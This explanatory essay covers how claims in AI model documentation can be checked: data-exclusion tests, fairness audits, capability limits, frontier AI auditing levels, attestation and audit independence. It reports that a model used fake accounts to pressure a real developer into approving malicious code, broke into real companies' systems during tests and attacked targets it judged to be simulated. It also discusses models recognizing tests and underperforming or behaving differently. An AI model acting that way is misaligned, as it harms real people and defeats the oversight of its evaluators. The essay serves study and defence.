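The same uncertainty makes it hard to know whether a safer-looking model has improved. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would be more likely than test awareness to improve behavior in real use.

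Bad test results are harder to dismiss than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a fault even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. In July the model had apparently treated a real person as part of a test, so real people have little protection from a model that attacks only when it thinks its targets are simulated.

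Good results are more open to doubt. As Apollo Research (2026) points out, a model that recognizes tests and is capable of deception could look harmless before release and act differently afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that awareness of tests is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its assessment. This warning is on page 68, so a buyer who reads only the overall rating may never see it. A specialist will take it into account but can't correct for the effect without knowing its size, which cheema found missing from the Mythos 5.2 card.

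### Seeing without knowing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue more broadly in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) that being able to see inside a system doesn't necessarily let people understand it or hold its makers to account. A hospital committee can read "0.83", for example, without knowing when in the patient's stay Epic took its scores. Disclosure can also bury the important facts under everything else. A patient who does find a fault still needs the power to make someone fix it.

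Ananny and Crawford suggest examining a system as a whole, including the people and institutions around the software, as well as the software's inner workings. The sepsis model's usefulness, for example, depended on when doctors ordered antibiotics, which nobody could learn from the model's formula alone. They argue against treating transparency as sufficient, which does not imply that makers should disclose less.

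A harsher charge is "transparency theatre", that companies publish documents to look accountable, and perhaps to avoid stricter rules. The term adapts "security theater", the security expert Bruce Schneier's name for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. There is some evidence for the charge in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues, where vendors often treated a government form as marketing. But companies also publish results that embarrass them, which is hard to explain if they care only about appearances. The motive may also matter less than the critics think, because readers could have trusted any of the four documents above too much even if a sincere maker had produced it.

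Someone who has been misled can sometimes enforce a written claim. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI software summarized patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its software almost never made serious errors by inventing information. The attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. The state had a case because the company had published a specific number, whereas a promise of "high-quality, responsible AI" would have been much harder to challenge.

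There is less evidence that writing documents makes developers behave better, as Gebru and colleagues hoped it would. Preparing records for an outsider may do more to improve their behavior. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, that its models had broken into real companies' systems in three incidents during tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is a single example from the company's own account, but it suggests that developers look harder when they know someone else will examine the material.

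Withholding a document probably wouldn't prevent false assurance, because people also trust products for their familiar brand, a colleague's recommendation or the fact that other hospitals use them. Without its fact sheet, Epic's sepsis model would still have come from the company that ran the hospitals' records, and many hospitals would probably have switched it on anyway. A missing document also informs no one, since a hospital can't check a figure that nobody has published.

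## How can the claims in a document be checked?

Most published test scores have been reported by only one organization. This was true for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks in the collection of results assembled by Reuel and colleagues. To check a claim, a reader needs evidence that suits it and enough access to get that evidence. They may see only what is already public, or the developer may let them use the model's interface, run its weights, search the training data or read internal records.

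| Claim | What would refute it | What would support it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We excluded this data from training" | The model recites text that it could have learned only from that data | A search of all the training data, plus proof that the developer used nothing else | The interface to refute it; training data and internal records to confirm it |
| "Accuracy is equal across groups" | A clear gap on a fair test | A small gap on a test with many people in each group | The interface, plus cases with known answers |
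| "The model cannot do this dangerous task" | One genuine success | Repeated failures under skilled testers | The interface with safeguards off, and preferably the weights |

### Checking that data was excluded

Suppose a developer states that it left a publisher's medical textbooks out of its training data. The publisher may be able to disprove this just by querying the model. If the publisher had planted a random ten-digit number in each book, the model would have a one in ten billion chance of guessing a particular book's number, so reproducing it would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the book. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that auditors put similar markers, called canaries, in their private test questions to find out later whether a developer trained on those questions. Reproducing an ordinary passage is weaker evidence,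 because the model may have learned it from a website that quoted the book.

Confirming that a model wasn't trained on a particular book is much harder than disproving it. Models don't memorize most of their training text, so a publisher learns little if a model can't reproduce the book. Some statistical methods compare how well a model predicts a passage with how well it predicts similar text that can't have been in its training data. Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that these methods barely beat guessing in most of their tests on language models. To confirm the claim, a checker would have to search all the training data, then use records of the training runs to make sure the developer had handed over everything it used.

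### Checking that accuracy is equal

A hospital can check the claim that a sepsis tool is equally accurate for city and rural patients without seeing the tool's weights or training data, but it needs enough patients whose outcomes it knows. If the tool is right for 95 of 100 city patients and 95 of 100 rural patients, the true gap could still be about 6 percentage points in either direction. With about 900 patients in each group, that margin shrinks to 2 points. No test can establish that accuracy is exactly equal, so developers should state how large a gap their test could have missed.

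*Gender Shades*, which Gebru and colleagues cited when they proposed datasheets, is the best-known check of this kind. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through gender-classification programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. They used only the interfaces available to customers, and named the companies when they published the results in 2018. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

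| Company | Original test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The two companies added in the follow-up had error rates like those the named companies had had before the publicity, which suggests that naming companies made a difference. Five companies are too few to be sure, and the named ones may have improved more on this kind of photograph than on others. The follow-up also helped check the repairs. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for its new version on photographs it had collected itself, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found.

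### Checking what a model can't do

One success disproves the claim that a model can't do a dangerous task, but no number of failures can fully prove it. A model that fails 12 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The testers may also have given it too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may have recognized the test and underperformed on purpose. Testers also need a version without safeguards, because safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. If they have the weights, they can also check whether a little training on the task brings out the ability.

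To check a claim that a *product* won't help with a dangerous task, testers have to keep the safeguards on. They may have little time. SecureBio had 18 days for all its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, from getting access on October 26, 2026, to delivering its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It still reported the weak refusals in an early variant soon enough for OpenAI to update it before release.

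It is easier to confirm that a model *can* do something dangerous. Kovacs reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (2026) that OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating for cyber capability in September. According to OpenAI, a model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help.
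- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

A company might exaggerate its model's power for publicity, so outside confirmation is useful even for an alarming claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network in which the builders had deliberately left no way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 attempts that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

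The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they support the part of the definition about attacking a well-defended target. The results don't show that a criminal with an ordinary ChatGPT account could break into a hospital, because the test network had no security staff watching it and was smaller than most corporate networks. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended.

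Outside evidence for the other part of the definition is less complete. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, covers challenges that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. This result doesn't contradict the rating, because a model needs to meet only one part of the definition.

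### Auditing a whole company

All these checks concern one product or one ability. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed *frontier AI auditing*, in which outside experts would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. They have in mind companies whose models are at most a year behind the best and whose weights are secret. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

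1. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
2. Behavior that the developer did not intend
3. Theft of or tampering with models and data
4. Harm that arises from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence

A hospital that wants to know whether a system is less accurate for its rural patients would probably need a different audit, because this one has no separate category for unequal accuracy.

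Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. A company may also guard its public service closely but store the model's weights where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

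The proposal has four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Problems it can catch | Problems it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Practices that differ from the documents; hidden systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
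| 2: moderate | Months; part of the training data, sample logs, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years; weights, all training data, constant monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

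In the publisher's case, auditors at level 1 mostly rely on what the company tells them about training. At level 2, they see only part of the data, so even a million-dollar audit could miss the textbooks. They could search all the data only at level 3.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 and level 3 perhaps in early 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily. They consider level 4 infeasible today, but think governments may eventually need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

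Brundage and colleagues also set conditions for independence. A lead auditor should not directly own shares in the audited company, and the company's payment should not depend on the findings. An auditing firm should keep its audits separate from any consulting and avoid relying heavily on one client. Other fields typically limit one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues think the limit may need to be higher for AI because there are few frontier developers. People should wait before auditing a former employer or working for a company they have just audited. At level 3, someone other than the audited company should pay for the audit.

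Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. They know the practical problems well, but their employers could gain work and influence if developers adopted the proposal.

### Documenting the audit itself

Readers of an audit, like readers of a model card, need to know who produced it and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary covering the auditors' identity, the scope, the methods, the access and resources, the integrity of the process (how the company chose the auditors and who paid them) and any independent review. Throughout the summary, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits.

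Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They gave each item 0 if it was missing, 1 if the information was minimal and 2 if it was thorough. The average was 1.25 for scope but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. In their table, only three reports scored above zero for integrity, all written by developers. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute scored zero. An outside organization may therefore be independent without giving readers the information they need to confirm it.

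The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that states that nobody reviewed the work and explains why can get full marks for review. An audit card can help readers judge an audit, but it can't improve a weak audit.

### Trust but verify

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the law's reasoning. AI changes so quickly that legislating early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check those disclosures. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules.

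This approach requires people who can check the claims. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its network of evaluators and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will be better at collecting companies' claims than at testing them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so they may face the same shortage of evaluators.

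### Proving that a score is genuine

A developer that won't show anyone its weights can still prove that a stated score came from a stated model and test set. Engineers call this *attestation*. One method uses a chip with a protected area that is meant to keep out even the computer's owner:

1. The developer publishes a *hash* of the model's weights, and the auditor publishes one of the test questions and grading software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of a file.
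2. The chip loads the files into its protected area and runs the test.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the hashes and the score, using a secret key from its manufacturer.
4. Anyone can verify the signature and compare the hashes with the published ones.

An auditor can question a model without seeing its weights and without the developer seeing the questions. A 2024 study of NVIDIA's H100 chip found that this protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, has tried this method with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

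People still have to trust the chip. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret signing keys from some fully updated server processors. They needed physical access to the machine, which a developer has when it tests a model in its own data center. Running the test on a computer that neither side controls would be safer.

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip. It is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and it reveals nothing about the weights. Producing one takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, producing proofs for 1,000 answers one after another would take about ten days, and the largest models would take far longer.

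Neither method can show that the test was a good one. Even if the maker of the sepsis tool proved that it scored 98% on city patients, a rural hospital still wouldn't know how well the tool would work on its own patients. A genuine score also doesn't rule out that the developer trained the model on the test questions.

A developer could also run many tests and publish only the best result. If a tool is right for 90% of patients and its maker tries it on 20 different samples of 100 patients, the best score will typically be about 95%. Every step of the published run would still pass the check. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the test set and publishing its hash before anyone runs the model. Customers also need proof that the model they use is the one that was tested, which requires attestation from the live service.

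### Objections to audits

The most familiar objection is that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings. In an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some plants to a new system of pollution audits. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors at the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once and concerned pollution rather than AI, but it suggests that better rules can make audits more honest.

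Secrecy is harder to deal with, because auditors who see weights or plans for biological safeguards can't publish everything they find. Companies already show confidential information to outsiders during mergers, using isolated computers and staff who take no part in related business decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. The full report could go to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter version. This protects the secrets, but the public still has to trust the auditor. Standard contracts would help by limiting a company's power to choose a favorable auditor or suppress a bad result.

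A $600,000 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue about 0.1% of it, but could ruin a small maker of hospital software. Smaller companies need cheaper checks of narrower claims, and hospitals that use the same tool could share the cost of testing it. Voluntary audits also put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they pay for scrutiny that their rivals avoid. This is an argument for requiring audits of all frontier developers.

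Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for the companies they would examine or may do so later. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI and another writer has moved to California's emergency agency. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties. They also propose accrediting auditors and letting specialist firms work together. But training enough people will take years, and developers release new models every few months.

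An audit, like a model card, can give false assurance. Accountants have long struggled with an "expectations gap", because much of the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise considerably less. People could misread a level 1 AI audit in the same way, especially if the developer advertises it as proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its level and limits, that its conclusions lapse when the system changes in an important way, and that a public body be set up to inspect the auditors. A hospital would then see that the auditors spent three weeks on a version the developer has since replaced, and could ask for a new test before relying on the result.
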